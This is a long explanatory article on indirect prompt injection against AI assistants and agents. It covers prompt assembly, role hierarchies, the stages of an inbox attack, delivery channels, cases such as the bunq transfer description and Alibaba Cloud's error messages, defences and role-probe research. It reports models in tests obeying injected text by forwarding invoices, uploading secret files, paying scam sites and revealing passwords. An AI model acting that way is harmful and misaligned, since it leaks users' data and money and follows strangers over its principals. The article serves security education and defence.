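# How a prompt injection attack on an AI assistant unfolds, from incoming text to damage

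## AI assistants, prompts and prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. The attacker puts instructions in text the model will read and tries to make it follow them against the wishes of the user or the company operating the software. The instructions are written in ordinary language and can sit in an email, a web page or a shared document. The attacker needs no password and no access to the victim's computer.

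A language model on its own only continues text. It takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words turned into numbers, and produces a likely next token, then the one after that. An AI assistant combines a model with software that gathers text for the model, shows its answers to the user and, increasingly, carries out actions the model requests. Prompt injection exploits the way this software gathers text.

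### How an assistant assembles its input

Take an office worker who asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's unread messages. The worker types one sentence. The model receives a much longer input, the prompt, which the software puts together from several places:

- the system prompt, meaning standing instructions from the company that built the assistant (keep summaries short, ask before deleting anything);
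- descriptions of the tools the model may use, such as one for searching the mailbox and one for sending mail;
- the earlier turns of the conversation;
- documents that the software has looked up because they seem relevant;
- the user's new message;
- the results of any tools the model has already used.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the order of the prompt in Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. The prompt begins with a system message, the tool definitions and general instructions, followed by a message about which folders the assistant may write to and when it must ask permission, optional instructions from configuration files, and a note naming the current folder. The user's typed request comes last.

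A model's context window is all the text it has before it when it produces its next output. Engineers also use the term for the size limit, which Bolin defines as the largest number of tokens, input and output together, that a model can use in one call. Codex resends the earlier messages and tool results with every new request, so the prompt grows with the conversation. When the prompt gets too long, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version. Some assistants also write notes to a file outside the window and read them back later, so text can outlast the window in which it first appeared. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* recommends this technique for long tasks.

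The model processes everything in its context window together. Anthropic explains that the transformer, the design these models are built on, lets every token influence every other token, which gives n² pairs for n tokens. A window of 10,000 tokens has 100 million pairs, and some of them link a word in the company's instructions to a word in a stranger's email.

### Tool calls and the agent loop

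A model produces only tokens, so it relies on surrounding software to take actions such as sending an email. The model writes a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and fills in details such as a recipient and a message body. The software recognises the request, carries it out, adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again on the longer prompt.

Anthropic defines agents as models "autonomously using tools in a loop", and Bolin describes the loop step by step. The software sends the model a prompt, and the model returns either a message for the user or a tool call. If it returns a tool call, the software executes it and sends a new prompt, which contains the entire old prompt, unchanged, followed by the call and its result. This repeats until the model returns a message for the user, who then regains control. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

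For the inbox, the loop might run three times. The model first requests a list of unread messages, then requests their full text, then writes the summary. After the second step, the window contains text from anyone who wrote to the office worker that morning. Neither the worker nor the developer chose that text, but it is in the window when the model chooses its next step. Older designs looked up documents before the model ran. Anthropic reports a shift towards agents that fetch material while they work, which leaves even more of the choice of material to the model.

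The loop also separates what an agent does from what it reports. Every turn in Codex ends with a message to the user, but, as Bolin points out, the agent's output also includes any changes its tool calls made. Codex restricts only the commands run through its own command-line tool, so tools that a user adds from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

### Roles and their intended order of authority

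Because the prompt mixes text from many sources, the application labels each part with a role: system, developer, user, assistant (the model's own earlier output) or tool. The model cannot change these labels. The role is supposed to determine which instructions the model follows when they conflict. OpenAI (2025) sets out the intended order of priority in its *Model Spec*, the public document that describes how its models should behave.

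| Source of the text | Intended authority |
|---|---|
| Root rules in the Model Spec | Highest; no message can override them |
| System messages, from OpenAI | Above developers and users |
| Developer messages, from whoever built the application | Above users |
| User messages | Binding unless they conflict with something higher |
| Guidelines in the Model Spec | Defaults that give way even to hints from context |
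| Tool results, assistant messages, quoted text, attachments, images | None by default |

Prompt injection concerns the last row. An email that a tool fetches has no authority, so the model should treat any instruction in it as information about the email. For example, if the sender asks for a wire transfer, the model should mention the request in its summary.

The qualifier "by default" matters because users often want an assistant to act on what it reads. Someone who asks a coding assistant to add a feature expects it to follow the project's README file. Someone who says "do what Anna asks in her last email" has given authority to the instructions in that email. A model that refused every instruction in every document would be safe from this attack but useless for much of the work people give it. OpenAI therefore asks its models to use judgement. They should ignore instructions that have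 nothing to do with the task, follow those that the user clearly intended and that carry little risk, and ask the user when an instruction might be intended but could do serious harm.

A role also doesn't always identify who wrote the text. OpenAI describes the user role as covering input from end users and as "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". Users also paste in text that other people wrote. In one of the Model Spec's examples, a user pastes in an article on productivity and asks for help turning it into an email to colleagues. The article ends with an instruction to search the user's mail and forward the results to an outside address. The whole text arrives under the user role, although the user probably never noticed the last line. The model should draft the email, point out the odd instruction and follow it only if the user confirms.

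This order is a goal. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company's production models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, partly because no training can cover every situation and partly because models sometimes learn something other than what was intended. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record a further revision in August 2026, but the changes they list concern other matters, such as conversations with teenagers and questions based on false premises.

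### The origin of the term, and the move from direct to indirect

In September 2022 Riley Goodside published examples in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, was asked to translate text into French. The text contained a competing instruction, and GPT-3 followed it instead of translating the text. Goodside then added a warning that the text might contain tricks, but the model still followed the instruction. The next day, the software developer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). Willison was concerned that companies were already selling products that joined their own instructions and a customer's input into one string. Within days a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that answered posts about remote work, and strangers got it to recite its instructions and make political threats.

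In these cases the attacker typed the text into the application, which is called direct prompt injection. The usual victim is the operator, whose product misbehaves or whose hidden instructions leak.

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) asked what happens "if it is not the user prompting". Companies were then connecting assistants to search engines, documents and mail, so an attacker could place instructions in material that somebody else's assistant was likely to retrieve. The user is innocent in such an attack and is usually the one harmed. Greshake and colleagues called this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools, and on test applications they had built on GPT-4. They also named the email assistant as a likely target, since it reads messages from outsiders, has access to personal data and can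 send mail. The demonstrations showed that the attack was possible on real products but did not measure how often it succeeds.

The Model Spec's example of a pasted article falls between direct and indirect injection, because the user submits text that the attacker wrote. Greshake and colleagues count such cases as indirect injection, which seems right because the user is still the victim.

### How injection differs from jailbreaking

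Jailbreaking means getting a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, for instance by wrapping a forbidden question in fiction. People often confuse it with prompt injection, and Willison (2024) wrote a post objecting to this. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces the post's definitions, in which jailbreaking attacks the safety filters inside the model, while prompt injection attacks an application and is only possible if that application combines trusted and untrusted text.

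A jailbreak asks for something objectionable, so a model can in principle learn to recognise the request by its content. An injected instruction may instead ask for a routine task, such as forwarding an invoice, that is wrong only because of who requested it. No developer would train an email assistant to refuse to forward invoices.

Usage varies, though. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* notes that two standard references, the OWASP list of risks in language-model applications and the MITRE ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI, classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Greshake and colleagues also used the term broadly, including attacks in which users bypass content restrictions or extract hidden instructions. A product sold as "prompt injection protection" may therefore address only one of the two problems. An attacker can also combine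 them by planting text that contains a jailbreak.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison took the name from SQL injection, a much older attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to query a database. A carelessly written website builds its query by adding a visitor's input to the end of a command such as "find the user whose name is". A visitor who types SQL instead of a name can make the database run it, which might delete a whole table.

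Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The programmer writes the command with a placeholder, as in `select * from users where username = ?`, and passes the visitor's input separately. The database treats that input only as a value. If the input contains SQL commands, the database looks for a user with that text as a username and finds none, instead of running the commands.

In September 2022 Willison hoped for something similar for language models, with one parameter for instructions and others for data. A reader, Niel Thiart, pointed out that an OpenAI model already took instructions and input separately, and that injection through the input still worked. By April 2023 Willison considered the idea "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to implement on the current design of language models.

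The UK National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on computer security, now advises against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, argued that the comparison misleads experienced web developers into expecting a similar fix. A database engine handles commands and values differently, and every good remedy for SQL injection enforces that difference. A language model has no such difference to enforce, because it only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. Developers can train a model to give priority to certain text, mark the untrusted parts or try to detect attacks, but these methods add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally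 mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be.

Next-token prediction does not by itself rule out a model that nearly always disregards instructions in emails, because the role labels are part of the text from which the model predicts, and training can teach it to give them great weight. But training only makes this behaviour likely, whereas a parameterised query guarantees that the database will not execute a value, however an attacker writes it. An attacker facing a trained model can rephrase and try again. Next-token prediction is therefore a strong argument against any promise of a complete fix, but it gives little indication of how low the attack success rate (the share of attempts that succeed) can go.

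David C prefers to think of the model as a "confused deputy", an established term for a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy, but David C considers a language model "inherently confusable" and therefore recommends limiting what it can do once confused. One rule that David C finds attractive came from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then be unable to use any tool that the stranger could not be trusted with. That protects the invoice, but it also prevents the assistant from reading a message and acting on it in one step.

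### One attack on an inbox, stage by stage

Suppose the office worker has twelve unread messages, eleven of them routine. The twelfth is from a stranger, who opens with pleasantries about a conference and then, in a separate paragraph, asks any AI assistant reading the message to send a copy of a recent invoice to an outside address.

The *arrival* stage covers everything until this paragraph enters the context window. The stranger sends the email, the worker asks for a summary, and the mailbox tool returns the text of all twelve messages. Nothing has gone wrong yet, and a person reading the same email would probably just delete it.

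*Uptake by the model* comes next. The paragraph is in a tool result and has no authority, but the model treats it as an instruction. In the next stage, the *changed action*, the model calls the search tool to find the invoice and the sending tool to send it, before writing the summary. The worker had given the assistant both tools for good reasons.

The next stage is *silence*, in which the mail server accepts the message like any other, no program reports a fault, and the worker receives a summary that looks just like yesterday's. *Damage* follows when the stranger opens the invoice and finds the company's bank details and the name of a supplier to impersonate. *Discovery* might come weeks later, when a bookkeeper wonders about an entry in the sent mail folder, or it might not come at all.

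The worker's request was at least narrow. In an October 2025 statement quoted in *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025), Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, said that asking a browsing agent to put ingredients in a shopping cart is generally safer than telling it to review one's emails and take whatever actions are needed. With the broader request, an instruction found in an email looks like part of the task. Stuckey also called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem".

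Real attacks do not always pass through all six stages, and security researchers also divide them in other ways, for instance into a seven-stage "kill chain". If the model ignores the injected paragraph, the attack ends on arrival, and if it also tells the worker about the paragraph, the worker discovers the attack before it does any damage. An injection may change only the assistant's answer, making it misrepresent what another sender wrote. The false summary is then both the changed action and the damage, and the attack needs no tool call. Greshake and colleagues describe attacks meant to make an assistant unusable, which the user notices immediately. They also describe injected text that makes an email assistant send the same text to other people, so the damage stage in one inbox is also the arrival stage in another.

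## How injected text reaches the assistant

The stranger's email in the inbox example is harmless until its text enters the model's context window. It gets there in four steps: someone outside writes to a place the assistant reads, the software fetches that content, a converter turns it into a form the model can process, and the software adds the result to the prompt. The attacker controls only the first step. The other three are routine work that the assistant does for its user, and the attempt can fail at any step.

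### From the attacker's text to the context window

The attacker needs a place that accepts text from outsiders and that an assistant will later read, such as an inbox or a blog's comment section. The attempt fails at this stage if a spam filter discards the message or a moderator deletes the comment. In *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, McHugh (2026) calls the innocent-looking content around the instructions the "carrier" and points out that it often has to get past people too. For example, a recruiter who notices something odd in a CV may never pass it on to the screening software.

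For the attack to continue, the software must then select the attacker's text from everything it could fetch. McHugh calls a carrier that is never retrieved "a dud". The chance of retrieval depends on how the assistant searches for material.

An assistant that searches the web sends a query to a search engine and opens some of the top results, so the attacker's page has to rank high for that query. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a security company's report from the summer of 2026, describes two live scam sites whose makers packed their pages with search keywords to rank higher. One site posed as documentation for a Python programming library, and the other imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings.

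An assistant that answers from a company's own files usually retrieves passages by similarity. The software cuts the documents into short passages in advance and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. When the user asks a question, the software turns it into a vector q and compares it with each passage vector d. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between them, q·d / (‖q‖‖d‖), which is close to 1 when the two texts are about the same thing. Only the few best matches, perhaps five, go into the prompt, so the attacker has to guess what the victim will ask. In EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant, the researchers improved their odds by covering many topics in one long email.

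An agent that calls a tool usually gets whatever the tool returns, with no ranking by relevance. The stranger's email reaches the office worker's assistant simply because it is unread and the agent requested unread messages. Help Net Security's *How attackers poison AI tools and defenses* describes a malicious email that sits in an inbox until the assistant retrieves it while helping with a task.

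Converting content into a form the model can read sometimes removes injected instructions by accident. A web page arrives as HTML, the code that tells a browser what to display and how. Some assistants give the model this code, others extract the plain text, and others build an outline of the page as a browser would render it. An instruction in a part that the converter drops never reaches the model. Text inside an image doesn't reach it either if the model accepts only text and the software doesn't extract words from images.

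In the last step, the software adds the converted text to the prompt, normally as a tool result. The attempt can still fail here if the software cuts off a long page before the injected part, or if it passes on only certain fields, such as the sender and subject of an email. Once the injected text is in the prompt, it has reached the assistant, whether or not the model obeys it.

### Who can write to each channel

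The channels differ most in who can write to them.

| Channel | Who can write to it | What the victim does before the assistant reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Anyone who knows the address | Asks about the inbox, or nothing if the assistant processes mail on arrival |
| Calendar invitation | Anyone whose invitations the calendar accepts | Asks about the schedule |
| Shared document | Anyone who can edit it or share a file with the victim | Asks a question for which the software retrieves the document |
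| Web page | The site's owner, and visitors if the site publishes comments or reviews | Gives the assistant a task that leads it to the page |
| Code repository | The project's maintainers, and often anyone who reports a bug or proposes a change | Opens the project or has the agent work on it |
| Transaction description | Anyone who can send the victim money | Asks about recent payments |
| Tool response | The operator of the service, and anyone whose text the service passes on | Uses the tool |
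| Image | Anyone who can place a picture in one of the other channels | Has the assistant look at it |

Everything in the right-hand column is ordinary use. Security researchers call an attack zero-click when it needs no unusual action by the victim, such as opening a file or following a link, and most of these channels allow zero-click attacks. Gavish (2026) notes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that an attack may be possible even without direct input from the user. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) cites a controlled test in which a single malicious calendar invitation got Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, to reveal a user's saved passwords.

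Coding agents automatically load certain files from a code repository at the start of a session and treat them as instructions, so text that an attacker gets into one of these files carries more authority than text in an email. Check Point Research also found flaws in Anthropic's Claude Code, since patched by Anthropic, through which a setting in a project file could run an attacker's command as soon as a developer opened the project. That attack is closer to a conventional software flaw than to prompt injection, because the software executed the setting directly, without going through the model.

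Write access can also be legitimate. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let a seller control only the content attached to its own product. The seller knew nothing about the customer, could not change the public facts about the product and had no access to the assistant. The injected text told the assistant to promote the product, connect it with whatever it knew about the customer's needs, and offer help with the next steps. OpenAI's GPT-5 played the assistant, and six language models played the customer. In all 18 combinations of customer model and test environment, customers chose the seller's product more often than they did with neutral content. The average gains in the three environments were 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points. Simulated customers may be easier to sway than people, so these figures are weak evidence about real sales. But the experiment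 shows that an outsider who can write only a product listing can change how an assistant uses private information the outsider never sees.

### What a person sees and what the model receives

A browser displays only part of what a web server sends. The HTML contains programmers' comments to each other, descriptions meant for search engines, and styling rules that can make text tiny, match its colour to the background or move it off the screen. The server also sends headers, which are lines of technical information that precede the page and that browsers never show. A program that reads the code can take in all of this. Most emails are also written in HTML, so they too can contain text the reader doesn't see, and text in any format can include characters with no width on the screen. Words in images, audio and video transcripts can get past filters that inspect only text.

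Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, measured how often this happens on the open web. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 15,387 injected instructions on 11,722 pages. About 70% were in places no browser displays, including 7,887 in headers. The other 4,608 were in the displayable part of the page, so the researchers loaded each page in a browser to see whether a visitor could read the text. About a third of these instructions had disappeared by then. Of the 2,939 they could check, 2,703 were invisible by their criteria and 236 were visible. The criteria are somewhat broad because they count text as invisible when its contrast with the background is below 4.5 to 1, the minimum that web accessibility guidelines set for ordinary text. Some of the text they counted as invisible was therefore probably just hard to read.

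The team also tested whether a page's format matters. They took 100 different injected instructions from their collection, prepared each page in four formats, and had 13 models summarise every version, for a total of 5,200 runs. Then they checked by hand whether the model had followed the instruction.

| Format given to the model | Instruction followed | Model failed to produce a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
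| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Outline of the page as rendered | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response, with headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Plain text did worst, which Khodayari and colleagues attribute to clues lost in conversion. HTML marks a sentence as a comment or includes the styling rule that hides it, but in plain text that sentence looks like the rest of the page. The rates for the two longest formats were low partly because many of those pages were too long for the smaller models, which failed before they could follow any injected instructions. The outline avoids most of those failures and had the same 1.1% rate as HTML, so it seems the best of the four formats for summaries.

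Attackers don't have to hide the injected text, though. Users ask an assistant to read things so that they don't have to, so they may not see an instruction in plain view on page 30 of a report. McHugh distinguishes between placing an instruction in something that looks like legitimate content, such as a CV, and making the words invisible, such as with white text on a white background. An attacker can use either form of camouflage alone.

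### The bunq transfer

A bank transfer can carry injected text in the short description that the sender fills in, even though it has no hidden layer. Thomas Vissers and Tim Van hamme of the security company Blue41 tested this on the assistant in the app of bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers, and describe the attack in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (2026). They only had to send €0.02 to an account and write their instructions in the description field.

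The customer then opens the app and asks for an overview of recent transactions. The assistant fetches the transaction records, including their descriptions, and passes them to the model. In the demonstration, the model followed the instructions and showed the customer a request to log in again that appeared to come from the bank. This is phishing, an attempt to trick someone into giving away credentials, but it reaches the customer inside the bank's own app and can mention real payments from the account.

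The injected text reaches the assistant only if the sender has the customer's account details, the customer asks something that makes the assistant fetch that transaction, and the software includes the description field. Only the last condition is much of an obstacle, and the bank controls it. If later payments push the transfer out of the recent transactions, the sender can make another for two cents.

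bunq already had guardrails, meaning filters that check text for signs of an attack. They recognised a crude injection with high confidence. The version that worked blended in with ordinary transaction data, and Vissers and Van hamme argue that nothing in the description was obviously malicious when read by itself. It became dangerous once the assistant had put it in front of the model and written an answer from it. With bunq they discussed passing fewer untrusted fields to the model, separating data from instructions more clearly, restricting links in the assistant's answers and monitoring its behaviour. They then confirmed together with the bank that its changes had fixed the problem. All of this took place in a controlled test.

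### The Alibaba Cloud error messages

In the bunq case, a stranger used a channel that the bank had opened to strangers. The case of Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese provider of computing services, is odder because the text came from the provider itself. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that a developer was using an AI agent to run ordinary queries through the company's official command-line tool when, after about an hour, requests to several services began to fail. Some of the failed requests returned a 7,153-byte block of English text addressed to the agent. The text contained instructions to provide details that the queries did not need: the computer's login name, the developer's email address from the version-control software, the public internet address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's model name, task, operating instructions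 and permitted tools.

To rule out tampering by someone else, the developer first checked the server's certificate with a separate program, which showed that the response came from Alibaba Cloud's own domain. The text also appeared outside the official tool, but only when a request carried the exact string that tool uses to identify itself. When the string was slightly different, the server returned ordinary errors. A server can therefore send one answer to an agent's usual tool and another to a person investigating with a different program.

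These checks came from one machine, and another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour. But the company confirmed the practice on 2 December. It said a user's agent had made calls so quickly that a risk-control policy blocked them and returned a prompt asking for details of the environment where the task was running. The company said this was meant to separate suspicious automated traffic from normal use, and that it would use the details only for security. It promised to take such measures in future only on conclusive evidence of malicious use, and to stop returning them as prompts. Its explanation does not account for the developer being able to trigger the text with a single request.

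The developer supplied none of the information. Nothing that The Hacker News reviewed shows that any agent returned data, and Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any.

In this case, the injected text was almost certain to reach the assistant. The user had chosen the tool, the agent called it, and the software put the reply into the context window like any other result. An error message is also useful to an attacker because an agent has to act on it to finish its task. The fake library site that Zscaler found used the same tactic, with hidden text that presented a $3 payment as the way to fix an error about a missing licence key.

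### What surveys found on web pages and in email

The 11,722 pages in the survey by Khodayari and colleagues were roughly one in 100,000 of the addresses searched. The researchers consider this a lower bound, because their method may miss disguised or non-English instructions and their data may underrepresent pages behind a login. Site operators had written about 80% of the injected text. Most of the rest was in third-party material that a site hosted, such as job advertisements, and only 1.4% came from comments and similar contributions by visitors. Of the pages with an Internet Archive copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection at that time.

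The instructions were repetitive, with 54 templates covering 95% of them. The largest group, 8,469 instances, was meant to make a model produce garbage. Another 4,093 contained objections to the reuse of personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 were meant to make AI systems reveal themselves, which Alibaba Cloud also gave as its purpose. Reputation manipulation, such as asking for a good review, accounted for 1,521. Only 13 instances were aimed at extracting secrets or hidden instructions.

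Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) reports similar findings from a separate search of Common Crawl, a public archive that takes in two to three billion pages a month. Most of the injections found were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to gain prominence in AI answers, or attempts to keep AI agents away. Attempts to steal data were few and crude. Malicious injections grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from a very small base. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* presents ten more examples, which the security company Forcepoint found on live websites.

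For email, there are documented cases but no comparable count. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) reported malicious prompts inside harmless-looking emails. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) covers the company's analysis of a later campaign that targeted both the recipient and the assistant. The recipient got a password-protected attachment, with the password in the message. Hidden text could lead the assistant to summarize the email as legitimate or urgent, in case the recipient had overlooked it. The message came from a public-sector domain and had a trusted spam score, which helped it get past the filters. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

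Check Point Research reports that its products' detections of long malicious inputs rose about fivefold between March and May 2026 and approached 1% of everything observed in May, while the rate for short ones stayed broadly stable. Long inputs are typical of injection through documents and web pages, so the company reads the rise as a sign that such attacks are becoming practical. That is plausible, but the detections are not confirmed attacks. The company also notes that the prompts agents process have grown to include large blocks of outside content. More text of that kind gives a detector more to flag, correctly or not. The report's web figures come from Khodayari's survey and Forcepoint's ten cases, so they are not independent confirmation.

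There is much less evidence that the text works. In the summarising test by Khodayari and colleagues, models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs. Small models reading plain text did so most often, at 8%. Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments with no spending limit, and tested it on the fake library site in a sandbox with no real money. Four of 26 models paid: two versions of Meta's Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All four are now older models. Two others, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each judged the imitation of DeBank genuine in one test condition. No model made that mistake when the agent was also shown the official site.

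Outside the sandbox, the scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received some payments, but none for the small amount the site requested, according to SC Media. The scammer may have used the wallet for other scams. None of these web surveys identifies anyone who lost money or data because an assistant read a page the survey found.

### Cleaning and labelling content at entry

The simplest defence is to leave out whatever the task does not need. Vissers and Van hamme recommend keeping a transaction description out of the context window by default if the question can be answered without it. For example, the assistant needs only amounts and dates to tell a customer how much they spent in March. This defence works however the injected text is worded, because the model never receives it, but it fails when the user asks about the field the attacker wrote in.

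The software can also remove content that a person could not have seen. Mascellino reports that Barracuda advises stripping hidden elements and invisible characters before content reaches the AI system. This would catch many injections on the open web, where Khodayari and colleagues classed about 87% of the instructions they found as invisible. The software has to determine what is visible before it converts the page to plain text, because the conversion may keep a hidden sentence but discard the styling that hid it, and no later step could then tell that sentence from the rest. Stripping hidden elements will also remove some legitimate material, such as image descriptions for blind readers. Attackers who know about the stripping can put their instructions in visible text, as the bunq test did.

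Filtering by wording blocks legitimate text and still misses some attacks. Because 54 templates account for 95% of the web cases, a list of known phrases would stop most current injections, though many of those are harmless. But when Google searched for such phrases, most of the hits were research papers, teaching material and security articles about prompt injection. An assistant with a strict filter could not help anyone read about the subject, and the filter would still have let the bunq description through.

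Labelling keeps the text but marks where it came from. The software can put a web page under the tool role, wrap it in markers and state that everything between them is untrusted. Whether this helps depends on how much weight the model gives the label, and a model can notice an injection without resisting it. In six of the summarising runs, the model pointed out the injected instruction and complied anyway, for example by switching to German.

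A record of origin is also useful because ordinary code can act on it without consulting the model, for instance to enforce the privilege-dropping rule that David C favoured. Such a rule depends on which sources it trusts. The Alibaba Cloud response would have been accurately labelled as coming from the official tool of a supplier the user had chosen, so a rule that trusted that tool would not have dropped privileges.

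## Why the model treats the text as an instruction

The stranger's paragraph reaches the model correctly labelled as part of a tool result. Whether the model acts on it depends on how much the label influences the model's behavior compared with everything else about the text.

### Role labels as tokens

Before the model runs, the software converts the whole conversation into one sequence of tokens. A chat template, which is a set of formatting rules, puts a marker at the start and end of each message and names the role just after the opening marker. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) explains that these markers are special tokens that only the template can produce. If an email contains the same characters as a marker, the software turns them into several ordinary tokens, so an outsider cannot create a real boundary between messages.

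This protects the input, but nothing forces the model to use the boundaries. Inside the model, a marker or a role name is represented as a list of numbers like any other token, and its influence on the next token depends on what the model learned in training.

A model can reliably find out where a passage came from by looking back to the nearest special token and reading the role name that follows it. Edelman and colleagues show that even a two-layer transformer can do this. But training doesn't favor this method over others that work equally well on ordinary conversations. Short requests usually come from users and blocks of structured data usually come from tools, so a model that infers the role from the style of the text is nearly always right. It goes wrong when the style doesn't match the role label, as when a web page contains text that reads like a user's request.

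Nobody planned roles as a security boundary. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, recount that people got better answers from GPT-3 by writing prompts like a script, with a speaker's name before each line. With ChatGPT, this habit became labels that the software adds, and developers later introduced separate roles for tool results and the model's private reasoning.

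### Role probes

Ye and colleagues wanted to measure which role a model assigns to a piece of text, regardless of its label. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer gives every token a new list of numbers, called its hidden state. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some property from hidden states. Real conversations are poor training material for a role probe because their user messages have both a user's label and a user's style, and the probe could learn either one.

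The team therefore took neutral passages from web crawls and wrapped each one in five role labels: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. The words were the same in all five versions, so the probe could learn only what the label changed. For a token t with hidden state hₜ, the probe estimates the probability of each role. The team calls the user probability, P(user | hₜ), "Userness" and the tool probability "Toolness".

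Ye and colleagues first tried the probes on a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. With the correct labels, the model's own reasoning scored 85% for the reasoning role. It still scored 83% when they removed every label. When they labelled the entire conversation as user text, it scored 85%, with a Userness of only 2%. The probes had learned only the effect of labels, yet they responded to style when the labels were missing or wrong. The researchers conclude that the model represents "labelled as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning" in the same way, and that style has the stronger effect.

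The important case for indirect prompt injection is text that sounds like a user wrote it but is labeled as tool output. Researchers measured this case on four open-weight models.

| Model | Userness under user label | Userness under tool label | Toolness under user label | Toolness under tool label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 0.0% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 3.8% | 10.1% |
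| Nemotron-3 | 88.1% | 78.7% | 5.3% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 4.1% | 19.5% |

Changing the label lowered Userness by only 3 to 12 percentage points. If the label determined the role, Userness under the tool label would be close to zero.

To test whether this matters for attacks, Ye and colleagues gave an agent access to a file of secrets and asked it to summarise a web page that contained a command to upload the file. They kept the command the same but wrote 212 versions of the text around it, varying the formatting and what the text claimed about the command's source. They measured the Userness of the command's tokens before the model produced any output. Across 1,000 attempts, the agent uploaded the file 2% of the time when Userness was in the lowest band and 70% of the time when it was in the highest.

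This is a correlation, and text that raises Userness might also make a command more persuasive in some other way. Ye and colleagues partly address this by showing that Userness still predicted success among versions that claimed the same source. Their own attack, which also depends on imitating a trusted role, succeeded about 60% of the time against six models from late 2025. When they reworded it to remove the imitation, it succeeded only 10% of the time. Leading models now mostly resist the attack.

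The probes need access to hidden states, so Ye and colleagues could use them only on open-weight models, all with between 20 and 120 billion parameters. Edelman and colleagues instead tested the behaviour of commercial models in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an agent handles tasks such as email and some of the material it reads contains injected instructions. Their injected text imitated the style and formatting of a user message. Models refuse some tasks no matter who asks, so the researchers compared how often a model carried out a task when the injected text requested it and when the real user did.

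Claude Opus 5 carried out 29.7% of the injected tasks and 28.6% of the same tasks when they came from the user. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 47.8% and 49.8%. Both models thus gave the injected text about as much authority as the user. Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest gap of the six models, carrying out 43.2% of the tasks when they were injected and 65.5% when they came from the user. In the experiment, the attacker could insert any text into a tool result, and the tool didn't filter it. The results therefore show what text the models can mistake for the user's, but give little idea of how often deployed products obey injected text.

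The team also asked models directly whether a snippet had come from a tool. Gemini 3.6 Flash rarely misjudged snippets because of misleading style, but it did misjudge those with imitation message boundaries. GPT-5.4 had more trouble with misleading style than with imitation boundaries alone.

Position and language also affect which instruction a model follows. Ye and colleagues found that the further text is from the start of the prompt, the less it looks like a system message to the model, and that inserting system labels made no difference. In *Position, Role or Label?* (2026), Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava scored nearly 1.9 million replies from 14 open-weight models. In every Qwen model, a policy at the start of the system message lost most conflicts with later lines, while on gpt-oss it won most of them when the model acted on it. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in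 Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that 12 of 13 models followed the higher-ranking instruction more often when the two conflicting instructions were in different languages, with an average gain of 3.0 percentage points. A change of language makes the boundary between two texts easier to notice, although it has nothing to do with authority.

### Where in the network the model commits itself

Other researchers have looked for the part of the network that determines whether a model complies. They mainly use activation patching. They take a hidden state from a run where the model resisted an attack, insert it at one layer of a run where the model complied, and let the model continue. If the model now resists, the state at that layer affects compliance.

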